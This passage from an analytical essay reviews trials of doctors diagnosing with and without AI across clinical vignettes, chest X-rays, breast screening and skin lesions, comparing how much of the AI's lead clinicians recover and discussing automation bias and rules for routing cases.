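A single doctor's list was much less reliable, sometimes improving the model's performance and sometimes worsening it. One would expect this if models tend to adopt a doctor's mistakes along with the good ideas, as GPT-4 seemed to in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Several doctors are less likely to share the same mistake. Giving the model several doctors' lists is similar to pooling, in which a formula combines independent answers, except that the model does the combining.

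The study was small, and few hospitals can ask several doctors to work through every difficult case. Asking several models would be cheaper, so a fair test would compare the doctors' lists with lists from other AI systems. Even if the doctors' lists were better, that would only support consulting doctors before the AI answers, not letting one doctor overrule it.

### How much of the model's lead doctors recover

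The trials used different cases and scales, so their scores are not directly comparable. One way around this is to ask how far the AI moved doctors from their own level towards its level:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{doctors with AI} - \text{doctors without AI}}{\text{AI alone} - \text{doctors without AI}}$$

A share of 0% means that access to the AI made no difference, and 100% means that doctors using the AI did as well as the AI alone. A share above 100% would be complementarity, with doctors using the AI doing better than the AI alone.

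| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Management trial | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 31% | 52% | 59% | 75% |

None of the shares reaches 100%, although the results of the management trial and the trial by Everett and colleagues are also consistent with a tie or a small win for the team. The 91% is especially shaky because it divides one small difference by another. I would trust most the comparison between the first trial and the one by Everett and colleagues, which used the same six vignettes and the same scale. Between those two trials, the share rose from 11% to 58% or 83%. Whatever the exact cause, doctors could do better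 with GPT-4 than they did in 2023.

But a high share doesn't show that the doctors contributed anything, since copying every answer from the AI would give exactly 100%. To tell whether the doctors used their own judgment or deferred to the AI, we would need to know how many of its errors they corrected and how many of its correct answers they changed to wrong ones. These trials instead compare doctors' final answers with their own earlier ones, as in the 73 diagnoses gained and 11 lost with AMIE. Those counts measure how well the AI corrected the doctors.

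When a model's lead over doctors is large, recovering most of it can still leave doctors several points behind the model. Suppose doctors had used o1-preview on the management cases and recovered 91% of its lead, as they did with GPT-4. They would have scored about 84%, which is 50 points above doctors working without AI but five points below the model alone.

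## Radiologists reading images with AI

Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI has not reliably beaten doctors. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest experiments on the subject, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospital system. Here the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average.

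### Why the AI's advice did not help

Every radiologist saw the X-ray. The researchers separately varied whether the radiologist also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's history, meaning the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 system called CheXpert, received only the X-ray. Both the AI and the radiologist gave a probability for each possible finding. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

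Most participants read each patient's X-ray once, but 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could therefore compare the same person's judgment of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at another hospital supplied the reference standard. Each estimated the probability of a finding after seeing the X-ray and the patient's history, and the finding counted as present if their average was above 50%. "Accurate" here means agreeing with that panel. The results held under other standards, including one limited to cases where the panel was clear.

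They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AI scored 0.85. A formula that combined its prediction with a radiologist's scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information missing from the AI's, though the possible gain over the AI alone was modest.

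The radiologists took the AI's predictions into account. Seeing them reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, and only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that the AI was inaccurate. But its advice helped on some X-rays and hurt on others. It helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and hurt when the AI gave a middling probability. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that nothing was there.

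To find out how the radiologists were combining the AI's predictions with their own judgment, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b\,\ln(E) + d\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here $q$ is the probability the radiologist gives without the AI, $p$ is the probability they give with it, and $E$ is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner has $b = d = 1$. The best-fitting model had $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, so the radiologists gave their own judgment nearly its full weight and the AI's much less. When the AI's prediction should have multiplied the odds of a finding by 10, they multiplied them by only 1.8.

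This underweighting, or automation neglect, can't explain the harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves only a quarter of the way in the right direction still ends up better off. The harm requires a second error, treating the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. This is the same double counting as in Amin and colleagues' mathematical model, but here it can even make people change their minds in the wrong direction.

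Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance of an opacity, while the AI estimates 30% from the same shadow. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, a radiologist who forgets that both estimates use the same shadow will treat the AI's as further evidence of an opacity. Giving it full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 71%, and giving it the weight these radiologists did would raise it to 56%. But the radiologist's 50% already accounts for the shadow. The only new information is that the AI rated the shadow as weaker evidence, which is probably a reason to go below 50%.

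The numbers in this example are invented, but the radiologists did behave this way. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, when they should have lowered them. The model implies that they moved in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and in those the AI increased their average error by about four percentage points of probability. In another 25%, where the model predicts that the AI should help, it reduced the error by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.5%, they could easily adjust too far, and the error rose by about three points. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses almost cancel.

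The second error is harder to fix than simple distrust. Telling radiologists to rely more on the AI would raise $b$, which would improve their judgments where they were moving in the right direction but worsen them where they weren't. They would have to learn what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading, and they can't learn that from a percentage alone.

### What the patient's history added

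Seeing the patient's history did reduce the average error, by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is more likely if the patient has a persistent cough, and cancer is more likely if not. This is a mild version of Meehl's broken-leg case.

The gain is small, however, and the panel that set the reference standard had also read the history, which would tend to bring radiologists who read it closer to the panel's view. Radiologists also have this advantage only if the AI doesn't see the history. Systems of CheXpert's generation were hard to train on doctors' notes because of privacy rules and the work of removing names, but a language model can read the notes along with the image.

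### How to divide the X-rays

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should read which X-rays for airspace opacity. Each X-ray could go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, depending on the AI's estimated probability of opacity. They assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 per reading, and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

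If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rose, saving the radiologist's time mattered less, until accuracy was practically all that counted. Even then, the best rule involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, and in most of those the radiologist did not see the AI's prediction. So for about half the X-rays, the AI alone was at least as accurate as a radiologist working with or without its prediction. Radiologists did better on the other half, which were mostly X-rays on which the AI was unsure.

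This counts against both having a human make the final judgment on every X-ray and leaving every X-ray to the AI. The rule is close to how Rajpurkar and Topol recommend dividing cases, but Rajpurkar also co-authored the experiment, so their recommendation isn't independent support. Nobody tested the rule with real radiologists, who might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases on which the AI was unsure. If radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

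### Which radiologists benefit

Some radiologists could benefit a lot from AI even if the average effect is zero. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such radiologists among 140 participants in the same experiment. They scored each radiologist's error on a scale of 0 to 100 across 15 kinds of finding. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect ranged from increasing one radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing another's by 1.4. The range was much wider for judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all.

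Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging, previous use of AI tools and skill did not predict which radiologists the AI would help. The result for skill is surprising, because one would expect the weakest readers to have the most to gain.

Yu and colleagues show how a study can find that weaker readers gain more from AI even when they don't. Some of the radiologists who do badly on a set of X-rays are unlucky, and will do better on a second reading with or without AI. When the researchers used the same patients to measure both a radiologist's skill and the AI's benefit, the weaker readers seemed to gain significantly more. When they used different patients for each, the pattern was no longer significant. This doesn't undermine Liu and colleagues' finding that junior clinicians gain more than senior ones, because seniority doesn't depend on luck in a test. But the chest X-ray data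 don't support that finding either.

The AI's accuracy was a better predictor, because its wrong predictions made radiologists worse. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. That would make sense if the important skill is knowing when to overrule the AI.

### Showing the model's reasoning

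Unlike CheXpert, which gave only percentages, a language model can explain its diagnosis, which might help a radiologist see the reasons for it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

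| Format | GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.)

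Pooled experiments had found no average benefit from explanations, so a gain of 12 points is striking. Spitzer and colleagues believe the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, which seems to have encouraged automation bias. Radiologists who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning. GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning had better advice. The benefit remained after statistical adjustment for this, but on cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists did about as well with the list as with the reasoning.

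Even with the reasoning, the radiologists did worse than GPT-4 alone. They rejected 6% to 9% of its correct diagnoses, which lowered their accuracy by at most 7.4 percentage points. The model was wrong on 20% of cases, and the radiologists rejected about 70% of those wrong diagnoses. Because they still did worse than the model, they can have found the right diagnosis in at most about 37% of the cases it got wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question automatically gives the right one, but a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to name the right disease.

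### Breast screening in working clinics

Breast screening, unlike most of medicine, has very large studies of AI in ordinary use. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, so AI can replace one while the other stays. Most of the studies test some version of this.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the mammogram. A single radiologist read about 90% of them, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, and the radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

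Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. A better sign is fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), the trial's final report, gives an interval cancer rate with AI that was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore showed that AI support was not appreciably worse, but did not show that it prevented interval cancers. The rise in sensitivity with AI support was statistically significant. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI support (75 against 89), but this difference was not formally tested.

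AI could take over more of the reading if it decided the easy cases by itself. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this using old mammograms from the German screening programme. Their AI decided the cases on which it was confident and referred the rest to a radiologist, who didn't see its assessment. On mammograms from two clinics that had played no part in training the AI, the results were:

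| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI when confident, otherwise the radiologist | about 89.8% | about 94.4% |

The combination did better than either the radiologist or the AI alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the mammograms without a human reading. The AI was less accurate than the radiologist, as in the colonoscopy study that found complementarity. But its confidence helped predict when it was right, so a fixed rule could use it to decide when to rely on the AI. The simulation counted only cancers that the original screening had found, which favoured the radiologists because at least one of them or their colleagues had caught each cancer.

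The company behind that AI, Vara, then put a related system into 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the resulting study, PRAIM, which covered about 462,000 women. Radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled 57% of them as normal. When a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again.

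| | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | Women recalled for further tests, with and without AI | Radiologists' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim result) | 44% lower |
| PRAIM, Germany | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% | No direct comparison |
| Danish national programme | 8.2 and 7.0 | About 20% fewer with AI | 33.5% lower |

*The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives MASAI's interim recall rates, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the Danish figures, which compare screening before and after AI was introduced. Only MASAI was randomized. In PRAIM, radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, and they tended to use it on normal-looking ones. Before the researchers adjusted for such differences, the AI group had a higher recall rate,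 4.5% against 3.8%. More than half of the extra cancers in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant.

Like MASAI, the German and Danish studies had no group in which AI alone decided whom to recall. All three are good evidence that AI helps radiologists, and MASAI shows that AI can usually replace a second radiologist, but they don't show what the remaining radiologist contributed.

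In the PRAIM group screened with AI, the safety net led to 541 recalls that would not otherwise have happened, and 204 of those women had cancer. Radiologists also recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the AI had labelled normal, and 20 had cancer. That is about 94 false alarms for each cancer, compared with about six in the group as a whole.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the study, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. Whether that is more accurate depends on how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra cancer caught. The women whom both the AI and the radiologists cleared had no further tests, so the number of cancers that both missed is unknown. But the radiologists' readings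 improved very few results among the mammograms that the AI labelled normal, which were more than half of the total.

### Studies that measured AI alone

Several recent studies scored AI by itself. The largest, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), ran Google's system on the old mammograms of 115,973 British women. The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next screening three years later. By this demanding standard, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first radiologist 43.7%. The AI also caught more than the human readers did in their final joint decision.

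The AI would also have recalled more women, 6.5% compared with the first reader's 5.5%. A radiologist willing to recall that many would have caught more cancers too, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the AI is at telling cancers from harmless shadows. The result was clearer for women's first screenings, where the AI recalled 7.1% of women, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, and found slightly more cancers, or at least no fewer.

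The choice of which cancers to count strongly affects how AI compares with radiologists. Radiologists did better than the AI in Leibig's simulation, which ignored cancers that screening had missed, while the AI did better in Kelly's study, which included them. The two used different AI systems, so the choice of cancers isn't the whole explanation. But researchers can credit an AI with detecting a cancer that every radiologist overlooked only if they follow the women long enough for that cancer to be diagnosed.

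Kelly and colleagues also simulated using the AI as the second reader, with human arbitration. This combination found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.3 for the AI alone and about 8.6 for two human readers. Some of the gain over the AI alone is to be expected, because any second reader adds another chance to flag a cancer. To show that the reader paired with the AI should be a person, a study would have to compare this combination with two different AI systems, or with one AI set to recall as many women as the combination did.

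When the same researchers ran the AI in two London screening services without letting it affect patients' care, it flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice as many as the human readers did. The researchers had set its threshold using mammograms from about 2016, and both the scanners and the readers' habits had since changed. Lowering its sensitivity reduced the rates to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. An AI working alone could have called back thousands of healthy women before anyone noticed. But the researchers found the problem by monitoring the overall recall rate, which doesn't require a radiologist to check each mammogram.

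The Korean AI-STREAM study is the closest to a direct test in a working clinic. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) covers 24,543 women in a programme where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Breast specialists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 5.7 with it. *The AI-STREAM Study*, a summary of the results, gives 5.2 for the AI alone. The AI also recalled more women than the specialists did. The specialists and AI together found more cancers than either did alone, which appears to be complementarity.

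The comparison was not quite fair to the AI, however. The study counted 140 cancers, all found by the specialists using AI. If the AI flagged a cancer and the specialist dismissed it, the woman had no biopsy and the cancer wasn't counted. The AI alone found about 128 of the 140, and under these rules it could at best have tied the specialists on cancers found. Its higher recall rate may include some cancers recorded as false alarms. General radiologists recalled more women when they used the AI, 6.9% compared with 6.3%, so the good result with specialists may not apply to every clinic.

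Other comparisons are mixed. *ESR Essentials*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, reports that in reader studies of standard mammograms, AI alone had an average AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. AI and radiologists were about equal when AI was compared with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening. This supports the suspicion that laboratory tests understate what doctors can do. For tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, the meta-analysis *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found that AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy.

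AI and radiologists can also make many of the same errors. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* describes 454 women who had survived one breast cancer and developed another in the opposite breast. AI alone detected 59.7% of the new cancers on mammograms, and radiologists detected 53.5%. The radiologists caught only 38 of the 183 cancers that the AI missed. Both missed the other 145, which doctors found by ultrasound, MRI or other means. For most of the cancers the AI missed, a better test would have helped more than having a radiologist read the same mammogram.

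### Is radiology an exception?

Emanuel and his co-authors are right that the evidence doesn't yet show AI alone to be best in radiology. In breast screening, AI is roughly as good as a single radiologist, or somewhat better, and the two differ enough that combining them looks worthwhile. But breast screening is probably an exception more because the AI's lead is small than because radiologists are especially good at correcting it. On chest X-rays, where the AI outperformed most radiologists, they did a poor job of combining its predictions with their own. When knee MRI readers worked with a more accurate AI, they made its results worse.

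The exception also doesn't extend to having a person make the final decision on every scan. The chest X-ray analysis and both German studies suggest that AI can decide a large share of images alone without losing accuracy, and that people are most useful on the rest. In the chest X-ray analysis, people were usually more useful on those remaining images when they didn't have the AI's advice.

A trial could settle whether radiologists using AI judge mammograms better than AI alone. Every mammogram would be judged separately by the AI alone, by a radiologist who sees the AI's output, and by a radiologist who doesn't. The trial would have to recall any woman whom any of the three flagged, even if the radiologist using the AI disagreed, and then follow all the women until their next screening. That would avoid AI-STREAM's problem, because a cancer that only the AI flagged would count in its favour.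 This design would be more efficient than randomly assigning some women to AI alone, which would require a huge trial, since even MASAI's 106,000 women left wide uncertainty about interval cancers.

The researchers would also need to set the AI's threshold in advance so that it recalled about as many women as the radiologists did. They could then count how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected and how many of its correct answers they changed to wrong ones, and use the same data to work out how well a routing rule would have done. The women taking part would face more false alarms, but a human would still read every scan.

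## Dermatologists judging skin lesions with AI

Several experiments on skin lesions, unlike most of the breast-screening trials, tested both the AI alone and doctors using it. The best known is *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020). Its 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 qualified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. They judged dermoscopic images, magnified photographs that show structures beneath the skin's surface. Each batch of 28 contained four images of each of seven types of pigmented lesion, including melanomas and ordinary moles.

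Readers diagnosed each image unaided, then again with one of four aids: the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, its probability that the lesion was malignant, similar images with known diagnoses, or the percentage of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

The seven probabilities raised readers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The single probability of malignancy didn't help, probably because it can inform a decision about a biopsy but not a choice among seven diagnoses. The similar images didn't help either. Readers spent more than three times as long on them as on the probabilities, and gradually stopped opening them. The earlier readers' percentages did help, so a second opinion was useful even when it didn't come from an AI.

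The AI alone averaged 77.7% across the seven lesion types. This average is the fair comparison because the readers also saw equal numbers of each type. The team scored 13 points higher than the unaided readers but only tied with the AI.

Tschandl and colleagues also simulated groups of three to five readers and averaged their answers with the AI's probabilities. The combination was right 81.0% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the groups and 76.9% for the AI on the same images. This is complementarity, but it came from averaging, and no reader in the simulated groups made the final decision. The abstract's statement that AI support beat both doctors alone and AI alone is true only of this arrangement.

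### Why the least experienced readers gained most

Inexperienced participants had more room to improve and were more willing to follow the AI. Those with less than a year's experience of dermoscopy changed 26% of their diagnoses after seeing its output, compared with 15% for those with more than ten years. Beginners would have scored higher by always accepting the AI's diagnosis, so their improvement doesn't show that they could tell when it was right.

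Experts gained about 13 points on images where they had been unsure, but nothing where they had been confident (−0.7 points, 95% confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI, which seems premature because the most experienced group had only 15 readers and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered.

Other studies have found the same pattern. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, pooled ten studies of clinicians with and without AI:

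| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinicians | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Dermatologists | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Non-dermatologists | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

Both measures rose in every group with AI, and non-dermatologists using AI did about as well as dermatologists without it. This is good evidence for giving AI to a family doctor who would otherwise decide alone. It is not evidence for preferring a family doctor with AI to AI alone, because the meta-analysis did not pool the accuracy of AI alone.

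### When the advice was deliberately wrong

In a later experiment with 155 readers, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the AI's correct outputs so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. The typical reader gained 9.5 points from the AI on images with genuine output but lost 6.3 points on those with altered output. Readers at every level of experience were vulnerable.

The readers had first diagnosed the same images unaided, so the loss directly measures automation bias. But it may not match the harm from an AI's ordinary mistakes. The researchers altered only the AI's correct answers, so these images were probably easier than the ones the AI actually misread.

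The experiment also provides one of the better arguments for keeping a person involved. The AI alone would have been wrong on every altered image, while the readers kept most of their accuracy. If we combine the two experiments very roughly, readers would be right about 57% of the time when the AI failed completely, compared with 0% for the AI alone, and 77.0% of the time otherwise, compared with 77.7%. The readers would then be more accurate overall if complete failures affected more than about one image in 80. A hospital might catch such a failure by monitoring its overall results, but only after some patients had received wrong diagnoses.

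Genuine AI mistakes did much less harm in an experiment by Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. Doctors saw a single photograph, typed up to three diagnoses and then saw one suggestion from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of their leading diagnosis fell by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points. They replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. But their leading diagnosis was seldom right to begin with, so they had less accuracy to lose. They also ignored much of the AI's good advice.

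### What happened when the AI improved

Unlike the pooled experiments, the one by Groh and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to a weaker or stronger AI. Some got suggestions from a real AI that was right 47% of the time. Others got suggestions from a version that the researchers had made 84% accurate by correcting about two-thirds of its errors. The main analysis covered 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors. Most of the images showed one of eight inflammatory diseases, such as eczema or Lyme disease.

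On those eight diseases, primary-care doctors' leading diagnosis was right 13% of the time without AI, 22% with the weaker AI and about 31% with the stronger one. Although they did better with the stronger AI, they fell further behind the AI alone, by 53 percentage points instead of 25. Dermatologists were right 27% of the time without AI and 36% with the weaker AI, which was 11 points below that AI alone.

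These gaps overstate the AI's superiority, because it chose among nine categories while the doctors could type any disease. But both versions had the same advantage, so it can't explain why the gap widened. A more likely reason is that the doctors had little chance to learn how good their AI was. They were told only that it wasn't perfectly accurate, and the analysis used their first ten cases. They did learn something from seeing the correct diagnosis after each image. When both versions gave the same suggestion for an image, doctors with the stronger AI accepted it about seven percentage points more often.

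Dermatologists' accuracy with AI also fell by 12 points when the button for making the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis was moved from the top of the list to the bottom. That drop was larger than the improvement the weaker AI had produced. A team's poor result may therefore be partly due to a poor interface.

Groh and colleagues mainly studied differences by skin tone. Doctors were about four points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, while the AI was about equally accurate on both. The AI's suggestions widened the gap by five points among primary-care doctors but did not widen it significantly among dermatologists. The researchers suggest that primary-care doctors may not know which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin. Testing the AI alone would not have revealed this wider gap, because it arose from how doctors used the suggestions.

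Results with newer AI are not clearly different. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested PanDerm, an image model trained on more than two million pictures of skin. In one experiment, 41 clinicians sorted lesions into the same seven types that Tschandl and colleagues had used. With PanDerm's help, their accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, again about the same as the AI alone, which scored 81%. The most competent clinicians gained 6 percentage points and the least competent gained 17.

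In a second experiment, 37 doctors and other health workers diagnosed 128 skin conditions from ordinary photographs. Graders scored each leading diagnosis from 1 to 4. Participants averaged 2.83 without PanDerm and 3.08 with it, but PanDerm alone averaged 3.6. Yan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to clinicians' selective use of the advice. They consider this a healthy balance between independence and support, but the clinicians evidently rejected too many good suggestions here.

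### Explanations and trust

Explanations might help dermatologists choose which of an AI's suggestions to reject. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built an AI that named the features behind its diagnosis, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and marked where they were. Clinicians had to tell melanomas from moles, first unaided, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation too.

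The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant, and the AI alone scored 81%. Explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%. But they trusted the AI no less when its reported confidence was low, which is when they had most reason to check it.

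Clinicians agreed with 63% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they saw no explanation and 68% when they did, although this difference could be due to chance. Without explanations, they corrected 37% of the AI's errors, but their overall rate of agreement implies that they also wrongly rejected about 20% of its correct diagnoses. At these rates, they would have been more accurate than the AI only if it had been wrong more than about 35% of the time, and it was wrong about 19% of the time. With explanations, they rejected slightly fewer correct diagnoses but also corrected fewer errors, so the 35% threshold barely changed.

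Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) got a better result in a follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, in which they showed dermatologists only the explanation the AI was most confident in. The 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a significant gain. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images twice, because the explanations always appeared on the second pass. The AI alone scored 86.5% on the larger test set from which these images came.

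The shares of the AI's lead that doctors recovered varied widely:

| | People alone | Team | AI alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues, seven lesion types | 63.6% | 77.0% | 77.7% | 95% |
| Yan and colleagues, seven lesion types | 69% | 80% | 81% | 92% |
| Yan and colleagues, 128 conditions (score out of 4) | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.6 | 32% |
| Groh and colleagues, dermatologists, weaker AI | 27% | 36% | 47% | 45% |
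| Groh and colleagues, primary-care doctors, weaker AI | 13% | 22% | 47% | 26% |
| Chanda and colleagues (2024), with explanations | 66.2% | 73.2% | 81% | 47% |

Readers closed nearly all of the gap with the AI when they saw a probability for every possible answer, perhaps because this showed them how strongly the AI disagreed with them. In Tschandl's experiment, readers switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI gave it a much higher probability than theirs. None of the teams beat the AI, but most of these averages mix specialists with less experienced readers. The best dermatologists may have done better with the AI than it did alone, while others did worse.

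### From photographs to patients

A photograph leaves out much of what a dermatologist uses in a clinic. There, the doctor can feel whether a lesion is firm or scaly, ask how long it has been there, and compare it with the patient's other moles. Groh and colleagues think this missing information helps explain why even dermatologists, allowed three guesses, named the right disease for only 38% of their images.

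Prospective studies, which follow patients as they come in, should give doctors back some of this advantage. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) found 11 such studies and concluded that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well. The AI's large lead in reader studies may therefore come partly from withholding information that doctors normally have. AI may also do worse on everyday images than on curated ones. The studies differed too much to separate these explanations. Dermatologists' sensitivity, for example, ranged from 42% in one study to 97% in another.

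The largest of the 11 studies was a German one with 653 melanomas, *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*. Its AI outperformed the dermatologists, but the researchers did not test how it would affect the dermatologists' decisions. Only one study in the review provided usable figures for dermatologists working with AI. It included 38 melanomas, so one more miss would have changed sensitivity by almost three percentage points. That is too little evidence to say whether dermatologists who use AI while examining patients in person judge better than AI alone.

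Tschandl and colleagues ran a small test of what AI adds after an in-person examination. They showed 11 doctors images of lesions the same doctors had earlier examined in person, along with the AI's probabilities, but didn't tell them they had seen the lesions before. Correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. The AI's advice apparently still helped doctors who had seen the patient, but the test had no comparison group that looked again without AI, and it didn't measure the AI's accuracy alone.

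The case for AI alone is weaker when the images differ from those it was trained on. The AI in the 2025 explanation study scored 86.5% on its main test set but 76.9% on images from a separate clinic. Tschandl's network named the right diagnosis for 76% of professional images but only 54% of photographs that patients took themselves. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that a consumer app tested in India recognized only 10% of malignant tumours. An AI that matches doctors on seven types of well-photographed lesion is therefore not ready to diagnose any image a patient might send.

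AI may still be good enough to decide who needs to see a doctor. On the patients' own photographs, Tschandl's network flagged 95% of those with skin cancer and cleared 59% of those without it, though the sample was small and contained no melanomas. PanDerm can also analyse images of a patient's whole body and pick out the lesions that look unlike the rest, which is impossible with a single photograph. In a test on nearly 200,000 lesions, it found malignant ones in 79 of the 80 patients who had them. It recommended 3,498 lesions for closer examination, while trained imaging staff chose 8,913. A dermatologist would still examine the shortlist, but nobody would have to look closely at the other lesions.

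## Combining judgments without giving the human the last word

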